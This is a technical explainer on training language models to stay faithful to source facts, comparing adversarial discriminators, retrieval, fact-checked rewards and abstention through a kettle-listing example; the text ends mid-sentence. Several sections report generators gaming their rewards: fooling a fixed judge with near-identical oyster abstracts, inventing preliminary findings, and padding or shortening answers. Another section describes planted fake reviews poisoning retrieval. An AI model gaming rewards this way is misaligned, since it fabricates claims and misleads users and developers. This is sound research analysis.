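The discriminator also beat the verifier here, even though the verifier's verdicts are always right. Bou and colleagues attribute this to how little information a right-or-wrong verdict carries when the generator usually fails. If the generator is right 10% of the time and writes eight answers per group, all eight are wrong in 43% of groups. The verifier scores every answer in those groups zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from them. The discriminator can still score a formula that is off by one hydrogen atom above one that is off by ten.

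Reading a capacity from a listing takes even less intermediate reasoning than counting atoms. A developer should therefore fine-tune on corrected reference answers first, and add a discriminator only if it improves the results.

### Comparing two answers with written reasoning

RARO, a method from Cai and colleagues, had already come close to the verifier's results in November 2025. Its discriminator generates written reasoning before it labels one of two answers as the expert's or declares a tie.

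| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making 24 from four numbers, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| General mathematics, 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| General mathematics, 3 billion | 39.0% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| General mathematics, 7 billion | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |

RARO scores 3 points below the verifier on the number puzzle and 7 to 10 points below it on general mathematics. The gap is probably wider in mathematics because checking an answer there often means solving the problem again, while checking a puzzle answer takes one line of arithmetic. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, the discriminator evaluates a double integral from scratch, gets π and picks the answer that matches.

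Without this written reasoning, the discriminator output a tie every time, and accuracy on general mathematics fell from 41.3% to 35.9%. Bou and colleagues' discriminators didn't use written reasoning, but they were often much larger than the generator.

Cai and colleagues also used the trained discriminator to choose among the generator's own answers. This is a better test of what it had learned, because all the answers come from one model and their style reveals little about which are correct. Choosing at random would leave accuracy unchanged, but a knockout tournament among 16 answers raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The discriminator had evidently learned to recognise many correct answers.

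But training didn't always move on to deeper differences. Without the replay buffer described earlier, the generator kept cycling through the same ways of fooling the discriminator.

### Two attempts at the same puzzle

Both VARL and RAL used Countdown-Code, but training with the discriminator alone barely improved accuracy in Damani and colleagues' experiment and matched the verifier in Bou and colleagues'. The two experiments differ in several ways:

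| | Damani and colleagues | Bou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Qwen3, 1.7 billion |
| Discriminator | 3 billion | 1.7 to 32 billion |
| Reference solutions | From o4-mini, 10% with an edited test | From GPT-5.5, all checked by a program |
| What the discriminator receives | Both files | The formula, and whether the test was edited |
| Generator updates | About 117 | Up to 10,000 |

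The evidence for the effect of the discriminator's size is the clearest, because Bou and colleagues changed only that setting. The score rose from 0.718 to 0.878 as the size increased. The smaller discriminators stopped improving or got worse as training went on, so more training would not have made up for their size.

Training length probably matters as well. The 32-billion-parameter discriminator needed about 4,000 updates to overtake the verifier. Damani and colleagues went through their 15,000 puzzles once, at 128 puzzles per update, which is about 117 updates. Each update used twice as many answers, but the generator still trained on only about a seventeenth as many answers in total. If the curriculum is real, their experiment may have ended in the curriculum's early stages. The bug-fixing run was also short, at about 170 updates.

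A formula made of four numbers also leaves less room for style than a Python program. It can hardly be wordy or stiff, so it gives a discriminator few superficial cues. A program gives many more, including variable names, spacing and the number of changed lines. Bou and colleagues left even fewer cues by removing everything except the formula and a note about the test file.

Their discriminators also got hints about correctness from the prompt. The Countdown-Code prompt stated that a valid reference solution uses each number exactly once and reaches the target, and the multiplication prompt called the reference an "exact-product reference". Cai and colleagues' mathematics prompt asked which of the two answers was correct. These discriminators therefore learned from more than examples, and part of their success may come from the prompt leading them to use arithmetic they already knew. The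 chemistry prompt contained no such hint, and the discriminator still worked.

No experiment separates all of these explanations. A developer can still act on most of them by using a discriminator larger than the generator, training for thousands of updates, and adding a sentence such as "A reference answer agrees with the listing" to the discriminator's prompt.

### Oysters and microplastics

The clearest sign that the discriminator has to keep learning comes from a task with no right answers, in which Bou and colleagues asked an 8-billion-parameter generator to write a plausible abstract for a research paper. All 5,000 reference abstracts came from medicine and biology, but the prompt didn't mention this.

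In one version, the discriminator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which stayed fixed. It received a real abstract alongside each generated one, and its prompt stated that the real ones were medical or biomedical. The generator received a reward of 1 whenever Haiku mistook the generated abstract for the real one.

The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 generated abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, although the reference set contains no environmental toxicology. Both of the examples that Bou and colleagues print earned the full reward. They differ in wording and in some measurements, but in both the exposure lasts 28 days and the average shell is 57.2 millimetres long.

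RAL's discriminator received one abstract at a time with no hint about the subject, but it kept learning. Nearly all of the generator's abstracts became biomedical, and their variety fell, then returned to about its starting level. The two discriminators were different models, which may explain some of the contrast. Still, a discriminator that learns from new examples would soon learn to classify abstracts about oysters as generated, since no real ones are about oysters.

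The curriculum succeeded only in matching subject and variety. The generator had no study to report, so every abstract described invented research, whether about oysters or patients.

### Grant abstracts with invented findings

In Bou and colleagues' last experiment, a discriminator improved a text without access to the facts behind it. The 32-billion-parameter generator received the title of a research grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and wrote an abstract for it. The 235-billion-parameter discriminator received the title and the abstract. The reference answers were about 20,000 real abstracts.

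To test the result, evaluators read a real and a generated abstract for the same title and tried to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real one by mistake. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

| Generated abstract written by | Five language models | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| The generator before training | At most 4% | 44% |
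| The generator after RAL | 35% | 55% |

The scientists, who had or were working towards a doctorate in a biomedical field, did no better than chance against RAL. The generator had learned more than vocabulary, as its later abstracts present a hypothesis, aims to test it, and experiments to rule out other explanations.

The generated abstracts also present preliminary findings, although the generator was given only a title. For a grant on treating acute kidney injury, it wrote that "our preliminary studies" had shown that a new nanomedicine protected mice better than the leading experimental drug. The real abstract describes a different particle, made of tellurium and caffeic acid, and a different test in mice.

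Another title concerns the search for proteins that could restore ageing bone marrow. According to the generated abstract, the team has already identified one, Zfp335, which works poorly in old stem cells. The real abstract reports no such discovery, because the project is a proposal to find these proteins. Both generated abstracts fooled all five language models and most of the scientists.

Training can reward such inventions directly. Suppose 60% of real abstracts mention preliminary findings and 20% of generated ones do. By the formula p/(p + q), the best discriminator that looked only at this feature would give an abstract that mentions findings a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75, probability of being real. For an abstract that doesn't, the probability would be 0.4/(0.4 + 0.8), or 0.33. The generator therefore gains by claiming findings, and the discriminator can't penalise it for inventing them,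 because the title doesn't show whether they are real.

The same kind of pressure produced PAAG's invented pregnancy, but the invention here is harder to spot because the writing is much better. The curriculum made the problem worse in one respect, because preliminary findings are one of the deeper features that distinguish a serious proposal from a vague one, and a generator that learns those features learns to fabricate findings.

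Bou and colleagues suggest giving both the generator and the discriminator real results as "a natural next step". A discriminator with the laboratory's results could reject the claim about Zfp335 if those results don't include it.

### What carries over to answers with source facts

The arithmetic experiments resemble the kettle case more closely. The question includes the numbers to be multiplied, so the discriminator has everything it needs to check the product. The kettle's listing likewise provides the facts needed to check an answer, and comparing 1.7 litres with two is much easier than multiplying four-digit numbers. Short answers to customers also leave fairly little room for differences in style.

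A shop offers less favourable conditions than the multiplication and Countdown-Code tasks in two ways. First, the reference answers for those tasks were all correct, because a program had produced or checked them, whereas customers' replies often go beyond the listing. A discriminator that gets better at finding deep patterns will also get better at finding that one. Second, a shop's answers can be longer. A reply that compares three kettles may contain a dozen claims, and a discriminator could rely on its style for a long time before a wrong capacity affected the judgement.

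None of these experiments gave a generator documents and counted how often its answers contradicted them. The obvious test is to run RAL with the listing in both prompts, use corrected reference answers, and measure faithfulness with a separate verifier. Some listings should omit the capacity, to test whether the generator reports that it is missing or invents one, as it invented findings for the grants.

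The same experiment could test the curriculum itself. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) trains separate discriminators to tell a teacher's outputs from a student's. One of these receives only the response, to detect differences in length, formatting or hedging, and another also receives the prompt.

A developer could regularly train a new pair of discriminators like this, one with the listings and one without. If the reply to the objection is right, the accuracy of the discriminator without listings should fall towards 50% while the other's stays well above it, as with the careless generator's 50% and 74%. The gap should then close as the generator stops getting capacities wrong. If the discriminator without listings stays near 100% accuracy, the generator has not yet matched the references' style, and training may still be rewarding little besides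 style.

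## Comparison with retrieval grounding

In the kettle example, the listing always comes with the question. In practice, a program has to find the listing first, usually through retrieval grounding, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages into the generator's prompt.

Retrieval changes the generator's input, while training against a discriminator changes how the generator uses that input. The two methods therefore correct different errors, and a team can use both.

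### From a question to a cited answer

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, describe a typical system, which answers general-knowledge questions from Wikipedia. A shop could follow the same steps:

1. Split the collection into short passages. Ding and colleagues cut Wikipedia into pieces of 100 words. A shop would cut up its listings, reviews and manuals.
2. Turn each passage into a vector with an encoder, and store the vectors in an index.
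3. Turn the customer's question into a vector with the same encoder, and find the passages whose vectors are closest to it.
4. Put the best passages into the prompt with the question. Ding and colleagues use five.
5. Have the generator answer from these passages.
6. Have it cite the passage that supports each claim. Ding and colleagues skip this step, because their answers are only a few words long.

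Retrieval can supply facts that the generator doesn't have. For one part of the benchmark in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Google researchers removed every question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer correctly without a search tool. With a search tool, the model answered 60% of the remaining questions correctly.

A single search is often not enough to answer a question. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking whether Emperor Wu of Han or Julius Caesar was older, and by how many years. The two birth dates are easy to find, but no single document compares them. The paper's proposed system checks after each search whether it has enough information, and if not, rewrites the query and searches again.

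### Four ways to get the kettle wrong

A system that uses retrieval can still give a customer a wrong answer, for four different reasons:

| Failure | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is not in the collection | The listing omits the capacity | Add the capacity |
| The search misses the fact | The search returns a review of a saucepan | Improve the search, or search again |
| The generator ignores the passage | The prompt contains "capacity: 1.7 litres", but the answer is "Yes, most kettles can do that" | Change the prompt or train the generator |
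| The generator misreads the passage | The listing also mentions a 2.5-litre version, and the answer gives 2.5 litres as this kettle's capacity | Change the prompt or train the generator |

Searches can miss the relevant fact. "Can I boil two litres at once?" shares four words with the review "I boil two litres of pasta water in this pan", but none with "Capacity: 1.7 L", so a search based on shared words would pick the review. An encoder may connect litres with capacity, but it could still return the listing for a different kettle.

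A discriminator can help when the generator ignores or misreads a passage. If the prompt contains the kettle's capacity, the discriminator can check the answer "Yes, most kettles can do that" against it and give the answer a low score. But if the prompt contains only the saucepan review, no training signal can supply the capacity. Training can at most teach the generator to reply that the passages don't give it, which is better than a guess but still leaves the customer without an answer.

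The generator and the discriminator should receive the same passages. Suppose the search fails for all of the thousand customers in the earlier example, 600 of whom own a kettle that holds two litres. If the discriminator still receives the full listings, it will score "yes" highly in 600 cases and "no" in 400. The generator can't tell these cases apart, so its best strategy is to say "yes" to everyone. Training would then reward guessing confidently over admitting that the capacity is missing.

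Retrieval has the opposite limitation, because it can put the right passage in the prompt but can't ensure that the model's answer agrees with the passage. For this reason, PAAG uses both retrieved reviews and a discriminator.

### Errors that remain when the document is in the prompt

Some benchmarks supply the right document with every request, so missing facts and failed searches can't cause errors. Any remaining errors come from how the model uses the document or from the grading.

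Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the FACTS Grounding benchmark with 1,719 examples. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that the document can answer, and an instruction to use only that document. In the current version, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 judge each response. A response fails if any of its claims lacks support or if it is too vague to be useful, such as a reply that a company "faced challenges" when the user asked why its revenue fell.

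Cheng and colleagues tested 15 models, including these:

| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| o3 | 36.2% |

Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors, with Gemini 3 Pro below Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 almost 20 points below GPT-5. In March 2026 The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that follows AI leaderboards, ranked GPT-5.2 first with 76.17%.

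It would be wrong to conclude that the best model makes unsupported claims in a quarter of its responses, because the judges make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, and their percentages imply the following counts:

| Judge | Accepted, of 252 grounded responses | Rejected, of 68 ungrounded responses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 210 | 33 |
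| GPT-5 | 183 | 46 |

Accepting every response would have matched the human ratings 79% of the time, more often than either judge did. The leaderboard averages the two judges' scores. If the judges make mistakes at the same rate on the leaderboard, a model that never departed from its documents would score only about 78%, so GPT-5.2 may be close to the highest possible score. This limit is approximate because the error rates probably vary with the model and the length of the response.

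Other tests give much lower error rates. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, asks models to summarise more than 7,700 articles and checks the summaries with its own commercial detector. When it launched this version of its leaderboard in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 all had rates above 10%. Vectara excludes refusals from these rates but reports them separately, so readers can see whether a model did well by declining difficult articles.

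Tamber and colleagues use a different judge, a language model whose prompt includes hallucinations that people have marked. Their *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists a hallucination rate of 6.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 15.9% for GPT-4o. On FACTS Grounding, about 30% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses failed, so the same model can look about five times worse on one test than on another. Hobbs and Hinson cite more recent rates, from October 2026, of 6.5% to 19.2%.

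All of these tests count whole responses, so long responses fail more often than short ones. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, and the errors are independent, a summary with ten claims contains at least one error about 10% of the time, and a response with 30 claims about 26% of the time. An answer about the kettle's capacity usually makes one claim, so a current model with the listing in its prompt should get it wrong much less often than the error rates on these leaderboards.

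### Updating, cost and checking

The two methods also differ in what they cost and in how easily a shop can maintain them:

| | Retrieval | Training against a discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The generator's prompt | The generator's weights |
| When a fact changes | Staff edit the listing and update the index | No retraining, if the new fact is in the prompt |
| Cost before use | Building the index | Reference answers, negative examples and a long training run |
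| Cost of each answer | A search and a longer prompt | Nothing extra |
| What the reader can check | The cited passage | Nothing |

Suppose the manufacturer replaces the 1.7-litre kettle with a two-litre version. With retrieval, the next answer can give the new capacity once staff update the listing and the index. A generator trained against a discriminator can also follow the change, but only if it receives the new listing. Otherwise it may repeat a capacity it memorised in training. The training is useful because it teaches the generator to rely on the listing, and a shop shouldn't use it to store facts.

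Training requires a lot of computation up front. Generative Adversarial Distillation, for example, took about 480 processor-hours for its largest student. Retrieval adds computation to every answer. Five passages of 100 words add about 500 words to each prompt, so a service that answers 1,000 questions a day must process about 500,000 extra words of input. Systems that search repeatedly need more computation. In Cheng and colleagues' search test, the models averaged between 3.2 and 4.7 searches per question.

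The difference in running costs matters less than it appears to in the table. A generator that has learned to follow source facts still needs them in its prompt, so a shop with a large catalogue has to pay for retrieval with or without adversarial training. The shop then has to decide whether adversarial training is worth the extra expense.

For customers, the main advantage of retrieval is the citation, which makes errors easy to discover. If an answer wrongly says "Yes, two litres is fine" but includes a link to the listing, a careful customer can open the link and find that the capacity is 1.7 litres. A discriminator gives customers no similar way to check an answer, because its scores are used only in training.

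### Training with poor search results

Retrieval often returns irrelevant passages along with useful ones, and the irrelevant passages can mislead the generator. Researchers have developed elaborate training methods to help models cope with this. Ding and colleagues tested whether newer models still benefit from these methods.

The experiments used two pairs of fine-tuned models, each consisting of an older and a newer version of similar size, and questions from four public datasets. The simplest methods differed only in the passage that accompanied each training question: the search engine's first result, a random result, a passage that contained the answer if the search had found one, or a passage retrieved for a different question.

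Two more complicated methods changed the loss. IRM, short for invariant risk minimization, trains on several kinds of search result at once and penalises uneven performance:

loss = sum of the losses for each kind of result + β × variance of those losses

If the loss is 0.2 with good passages and 1.0 with bad ones, the sum is 1.2 and the variance is 0.16. If both losses are 0.6, the sum is the same but the variance is zero, so the IRM objective is lower for the second model. RAAT, the other method, trains on whichever passage gives the highest loss and adds a penalty for the gap between the highest and lowest losses. Ding and colleagues call these losses adversarial, but neither method uses a discriminator.

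The table shows the percentage of answers that exactly matched the known answer, averaged over the four datasets:

| Training | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen1.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| First search result | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Random search result | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Passage with the answer | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
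| Passage for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

IRM scored 5 points higher than training on the first search result with Llama 2, but more than 2 points lower with Llama 3. The choice of passage also mattered less for Llama 3. On TriviaQA, one of the four datasets, the best of four ways of choosing passages beat the worst by 7.4 points with Llama 2 and by 2.5 points with Llama 3. Ding and colleagues express these gaps as relative improvements of 14.65% and 4.36%, and conclude that stronger models gain little from elaborate training.

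For the adversarial losses, this conclusion depends on the Llama models. IRM did worse than training on the first search result for both Qwen models, so it had no benefit that could shrink between the older model and the newer one. Ding and colleagues also tested models with up to 72 billion parameters, but only to compare ways of choosing passages. On one dataset, training on passages that contained the answer was 3 points better than training on random results for the smallest models, which had half a billion parameters. At 70 billion parameters and above, the difference was about a point, and which method did better depended on the model.

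Exact match is also a poor measure of faithfulness, because a model can get the right answer from memory and ignore the passages. Some of this training encourages that by pairing a question with a passage from another question while keeping the correct answer as the target, so the model learns to give an answer that its source doesn't support. In a shop, this would mean training the generator to write "No, it holds 1.7 litres" when its prompt contains only the listing for a dress. A developer who wants faithful answers should change the target in such examples to "The listing doesn't give the capacity."

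### Training against planted documents

Irrelevant passages get into the prompt by accident, but someone could also plant false ones. A competitor might post a fake review of the kettle that reads "Mine boils two litres every morning." Ding and colleagues describe, but did not test, a method called ATM that prepares a generator for planted passages by training it against a second model, the attacker.

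The attacker fabricates documents and mixes them with the retrieved ones. The generator then learns to raise

probability of the correct answer with the fabricated documents − distance between its outputs with and without them

Suppose the generator gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 when it has only the genuine passages, and 0.5 when the fake review is added. If the distance is the difference between these probabilities, 0.4, subtracting it from the second probability gives 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If training raises the second probability to 0.8, the distance falls to 0.1 and the result rises to 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. The attacker and the generator train in turns for several rounds, much like a discriminator and a generator.

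Both methods are called adversarial, but ATM's attacker changes the documents the generator receives, while a discriminator scores the answers it writes. The attacker trains the generator to resist bad sources, and the discriminator trains it to agree with the sources it has. These aims can conflict if the facts given to the discriminator include the fake review, because the discriminator may reward "Yes, two litres is fine", which the review supports.

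A shop that lets anyone post reviews may need both kinds of training. It also has to set which source takes priority, for example by labelling the listing as more reliable than the reviews in both models' prompts. ATM can help only if the prompt also contains enough genuine information, because if the search returns only the fake review, the generator has no basis for rejecting it.

### Whether stronger models will need discriminators less

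Ding and colleagues' results raise the possibility that discriminators will also become less useful as models improve. Their explanation is that newer models can already pick out the relevant passage, so special training has little left to teach them. Discriminators would likewise have little to add if newer models already stayed faithful to their sources, but newer models don't reliably do this. On the leaderboards, some did worse than the models they replaced.

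Experiments so far have not found that the gains from using a discriminator shrink as models get larger. In Generative Adversarial Distillation, the gain over likelihood training was about 1.5 points for all three sizes of student. In Cai and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the gain over fine-tuning grew from 5.6 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 15.2 at 7 billion. One likely reason is that the discriminator grew along with the generator. A passage-selection rule or a variance penalty doesn't improve when the model does.

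But these experiments measured general answer quality and mathematics, and compared models of different sizes from the same generation. Ding and colleagues found the largest change between two generations of Llama. A direct test would be to fine-tune an older and a newer generator of the same size on corrected reference answers with retrieved passages, then continue training each with and without a discriminator. If the discriminator prevents fewer unsupported answers in the newer model, it is becoming less useful. This will probably happen first with short questions like the one about the kettle, where current models make few mistakes, and later with long answers that combine many passages.

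## Comparison with fact-checked rewards, abstention and later checking

The closest alternative to a discriminator is a fact-checker that compares each answer with evidence and doesn't change while the generator trains. A developer can use its results as the reward without changing the rest of the training program. Two other approaches are training the generator to abstain when it lacks a fact, and checking its answers during or after generation.

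### A reward for answers without contradictions

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues call their method Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward, or Binary RAR. They trained two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters, on questions from real chatbot conversations.

1. **Collect evidence.** Before training, a program searches the web for each question, using an existing response as the query, and saves up to ten pages. It drops questions with fewer than three pages.
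2. **Sample.** The generator writes a group of answers to each question.
3. **Retrieve.** For each answer, the program picks the eight most relevant passages from the saved pages.
4. **Verify.** A larger model, Qwen3-32B, receives the question, the whole answer and the passages, and checks for contradictions.
5. **Score.** The reward is 1 if there are no contradictions and 0 otherwise.
6. **Update.** The generator trains on these rewards with GRPO.

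A shop would use the listing instead of the saved pages. The table shows this reward for the four kettle answers from the earlier GRPO example, where the discriminator gave the false "yes" its highest score.

| Answer | Advantage from the discriminator | Binary reward | Advantage from the binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | −1.10 | 1 | 1 |
| "No, it holds 1.5 litres." | −0.73 | 0 | −1 |
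| "No, it holds 1.7 litres." | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| "Yes, two litres is fine." | 1.46 | 0 | −1 |

Both false answers now become less likely, but "I don't know" gains as much as the correct answer. A second term keeps the generator from always abstaining:

objective = average reward − β × KL(generator‖original model)

The KL divergence grows as the generator moves away from the original model, and β sets how much that costs. The answer probabilities that maximise this objective have a simple form:

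new probability ∝ original probability × e^(reward/β)

The formula multiplies the probability of every answer with a reward of 1 by the same factor, so these answers keep their original proportions. Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, abstains 10% of the time and is wrong 60% of the time. With β at 0.001, the wrong answers almost disappear, leaving 75% correct answers and 25% abstentions. On a harder question, where the original model is correct 4% of the time and abstains 16% of the time, the result is 20% correct answers and 80% abstentions. The generator therefore abstains most on questions it seldom answered correctly before. Real training stops well short of this ideal solution, but it changes the model in the same direction. The original model must also abstain sometimes, because the formula can't raise a probability of zero.

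### Results on short answers, long answers and other skills

Chen, Asai and colleagues tested the 8-billion-parameter model on PopQA, which has short factual questions, and GPQA, which has hard multiple-choice science questions. The shares of correct answers below are calculated from their other figures.

| | PopQA before | PopQA after | GPQA before | GPQA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
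| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Abstained | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

On PopQA, the model gave up about one correct answer for every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA, it gave up about one for every five. When the prompt required a best guess, accuracy hardly changed on either test, so the model had not lost the knowledge behind the answers it withheld.

For long answers, the share of claims that were wrong fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, averaged over two tests. On the test that asks for biographies, the average answer shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out false claims.

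The average score on ten tests of other skills, including mathematics, programming and following instructions, rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Chen, Asai and colleagues helped protect this result by stopping training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%.

A later comparison was less favourable. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, trained the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with Binary RAR and measured VeriScore, which counts missing facts as well as false ones. Qwen's average rose only from 65.6 to 65.8, although a Llama model's rose from 61.5 to 68.1. The metric probably doesn't explain Qwen's small gain, because VeriScore should rise by many points if more than half of the false claims disappear and the number of correct ones stays level. Differences in the training data or settings seem more likely explanations.

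These tests also measure factuality rather than faithfulness, because the models mostly answered from memory. A shop's task should be easier, since the generator and the checker would both have the listing.

### Rewards that discourage short or vague answers

A fixed reward encourages shortcuts. In experiments by Chen, Asai and colleagues, the generator wrote very short answers when β was too low, which had fewer claims to get wrong. When they replaced the binary reward with the share of claims that the evidence didn't contradict, the generator added true statements that had little to do with the question. When the checker instead rated answers from 0 to 10, the generator learned to write in the styles that the checker rated higher.

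Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta ran into similar problems in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026). They asked an early version of their model "Who is Leon Wildes?" It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that few details were available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. This answer would do very well on a score that counts only true claims.

Their reward has three parts:

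reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × B

T is the number of claims in the answer and F is the number that web search results support. B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The first part measures precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

The "+ 1" prevents division by zero, but it also favours longer answers. One true claim scores 1/2, ten score 10/11, and fifty score 50/51. This may be why the number of supported claims rose even when λ was zero. The table gives averages over six tests for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The win rate is how often a stronger judge, GPT-4o, preferred the new answer to the original model's.

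| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding detail without relevance gave the best precision and the worst win rate, because the model padded its answers with general facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained their main model without the detail term, so the relevance term is the main protection against this padding.

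Their reward treats abstention very differently from how Binary RAR does. "I don't know" contains no claims, so the reward's first two terms are zero, as they are for "Yes, two litres is fine". If the language model that judges relevance rates the confident reply higher, that false answer scores 0.1 more than the abstention. A shop using this reward would have to add a separate rule for abstentions.

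Checking every sampled answer also takes a lot of time and computing power. The original VeriScore program took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by checking the claims in parallel, using eight copies of a 70-billion-parameter model on 32 H100 processors. Binary RAR checks the whole answer at once, which is two to four times faster than checking claim by claim.

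Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, search for evidence before training rather than during it. They sample eight answers to each question from the original model, check the claims against Wikipedia, and keep the supported claims as a checklist. During training, part of the reward is the share of the checklist that a new answer covers correctly. If a shop's checklist for the kettle contained "capacity: 1.7 litres", the reply "I don't know" would cover none of it, so this part of the reward encourages the generator to answer when it can.

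### Using a checker to write training examples

A fact-checker can also improve the training data instead of supplying a reward. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a checker called FENCE to label each claim as supported, contradicted or unverified and to explain why.

The generator writes several answers to a question. FENCE checks each claim against material from a search engine, Wikipedia and a database of facts. If FENCE finds a claim false, the program prompts the generator to judge whether the claim is true without giving it any documents. If the generator outputs "unknown", the program deletes the claim. Otherwise, the generator corrects the claim using FENCE's explanation and continues writing from the corrected text.

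The program deletes less familiar false claims instead of correcting them because earlier research found that training a model to state facts it barely knows can make it hallucinate more. With these deletions, 65.4% of the claims in the trained model's answers were true, compared with 64.4% when the program corrected every false claim and 51.0% for the original Llama 3 model. The test used 100 biographies, which is too few to establish a one-point difference.

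The generator then trains on the highest-scoring answers, and after that with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a better answer relative to a worse one. All these answers were produced before the training began, so they may not include mistakes that the generator starts making later.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that DPO reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 61.9% to 53.4%, far less than Binary RAR did. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that DPO and GRPO reached almost the same precision, at 67.8% and 68.1%, but the DPO model's answers were preferred to the original model's in only 37.8% of comparisons.

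Corrections are simpler with a product listing, because the generator doesn't need to have memorised the capacity. The checker can replace 1.5 litres with 1.7, and the corrected answer can serve as a reference for fine-tuning or for a discriminator.

### A fixed standard and a moving one

A fact-checker scores how well evidence supports an answer, while a discriminator scores how closely the answer resembles the references. An answer can do well on one score and badly on the other. "Capacity 1.7 L, therefore 2 L exceeds capacity" would pass a fact-checker, but a discriminator might reject it as stiff. A discriminator that has learned mainly style might accept "Yes, two litres is fine", even though it contradicts the 1.7 L capacity.

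Random mistakes by the checker do less harm than one might expect. Suppose it accepts 85% of true answers and 9% of false ones, close to the rates that Hobbs and Hinson measured for claims from RAGTruth. If a share t of the generator's answers is true, the average reward is

0.85t + 0.09(1 − t) = 0.09 + 0.76t

The reward still rises with t, only more slowly than it would with a perfect checker.

Systematic mistakes by the checker are more dangerous. Suppose it always accepts "It boils up to two litres" because it confuses the volume with a limit on boiling time. Once the generator writes this sentence, the reward makes the sentence more common, and a fixed checker keeps accepting it. A discriminator that keeps learning would soon start to reject it.

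However, the discriminator's flexibility means its score can't measure progress. A checker's pass rate keeps the same meaning throughout training unless the generator learns to exploit the checker. The developer can therefore compare pass rates from the first and fourth weeks, and test a sample by hand.

The two methods also need different data. A fact-checked reward needs evidence for every question but no reference answers. It works well for questions about capacity and much less well for questions such as whether the kettle looks elegant. A discriminator needs reference answers but can learn qualities that no one has turned into a rule. A developer who has both kinds of data can multiply the two scores, as in VARL.

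The evidence on factual consistency is more direct for fact-checked rewards than for a discriminator, because the experiments with those rewards counted false claims before and after training. However, the experiments did not include a discriminator for comparison, and neither Binary RAR nor Meta's reward was tested mainly on answers from supplied documents. A shop would have to compare the two methods on such answers itself.

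### Generating answers and judging them

Abstention is useful when the generator doesn't have the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model trained only to predict text will make errors in such cases, even if its training text contains none.

Their argument uses the generator to classify answers as valid or wrong. If V of the plausible answers to a question are valid and E are errors, the rule calls an answer valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/E. The test set draws half its examples from the valid training text and half at random from the errors. If the rule rejects a share a of the valid examples and accepts a share b of the errors, its misclassification rate is (a + b)/2.

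Now consider what the model writes:

- The rule accepts b × E different errors, each with a probability above 1/E. Together they have a probability of at least b.
- In the training text, answers that the rule rejects have a total probability of a. If the model's probabilities are well matched to that text, it gives these answers about the same total. The valid ones among them can account for at most V/E of it, because each has a probability of 1/E or less. The rest must be errors.

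Adding the two gives

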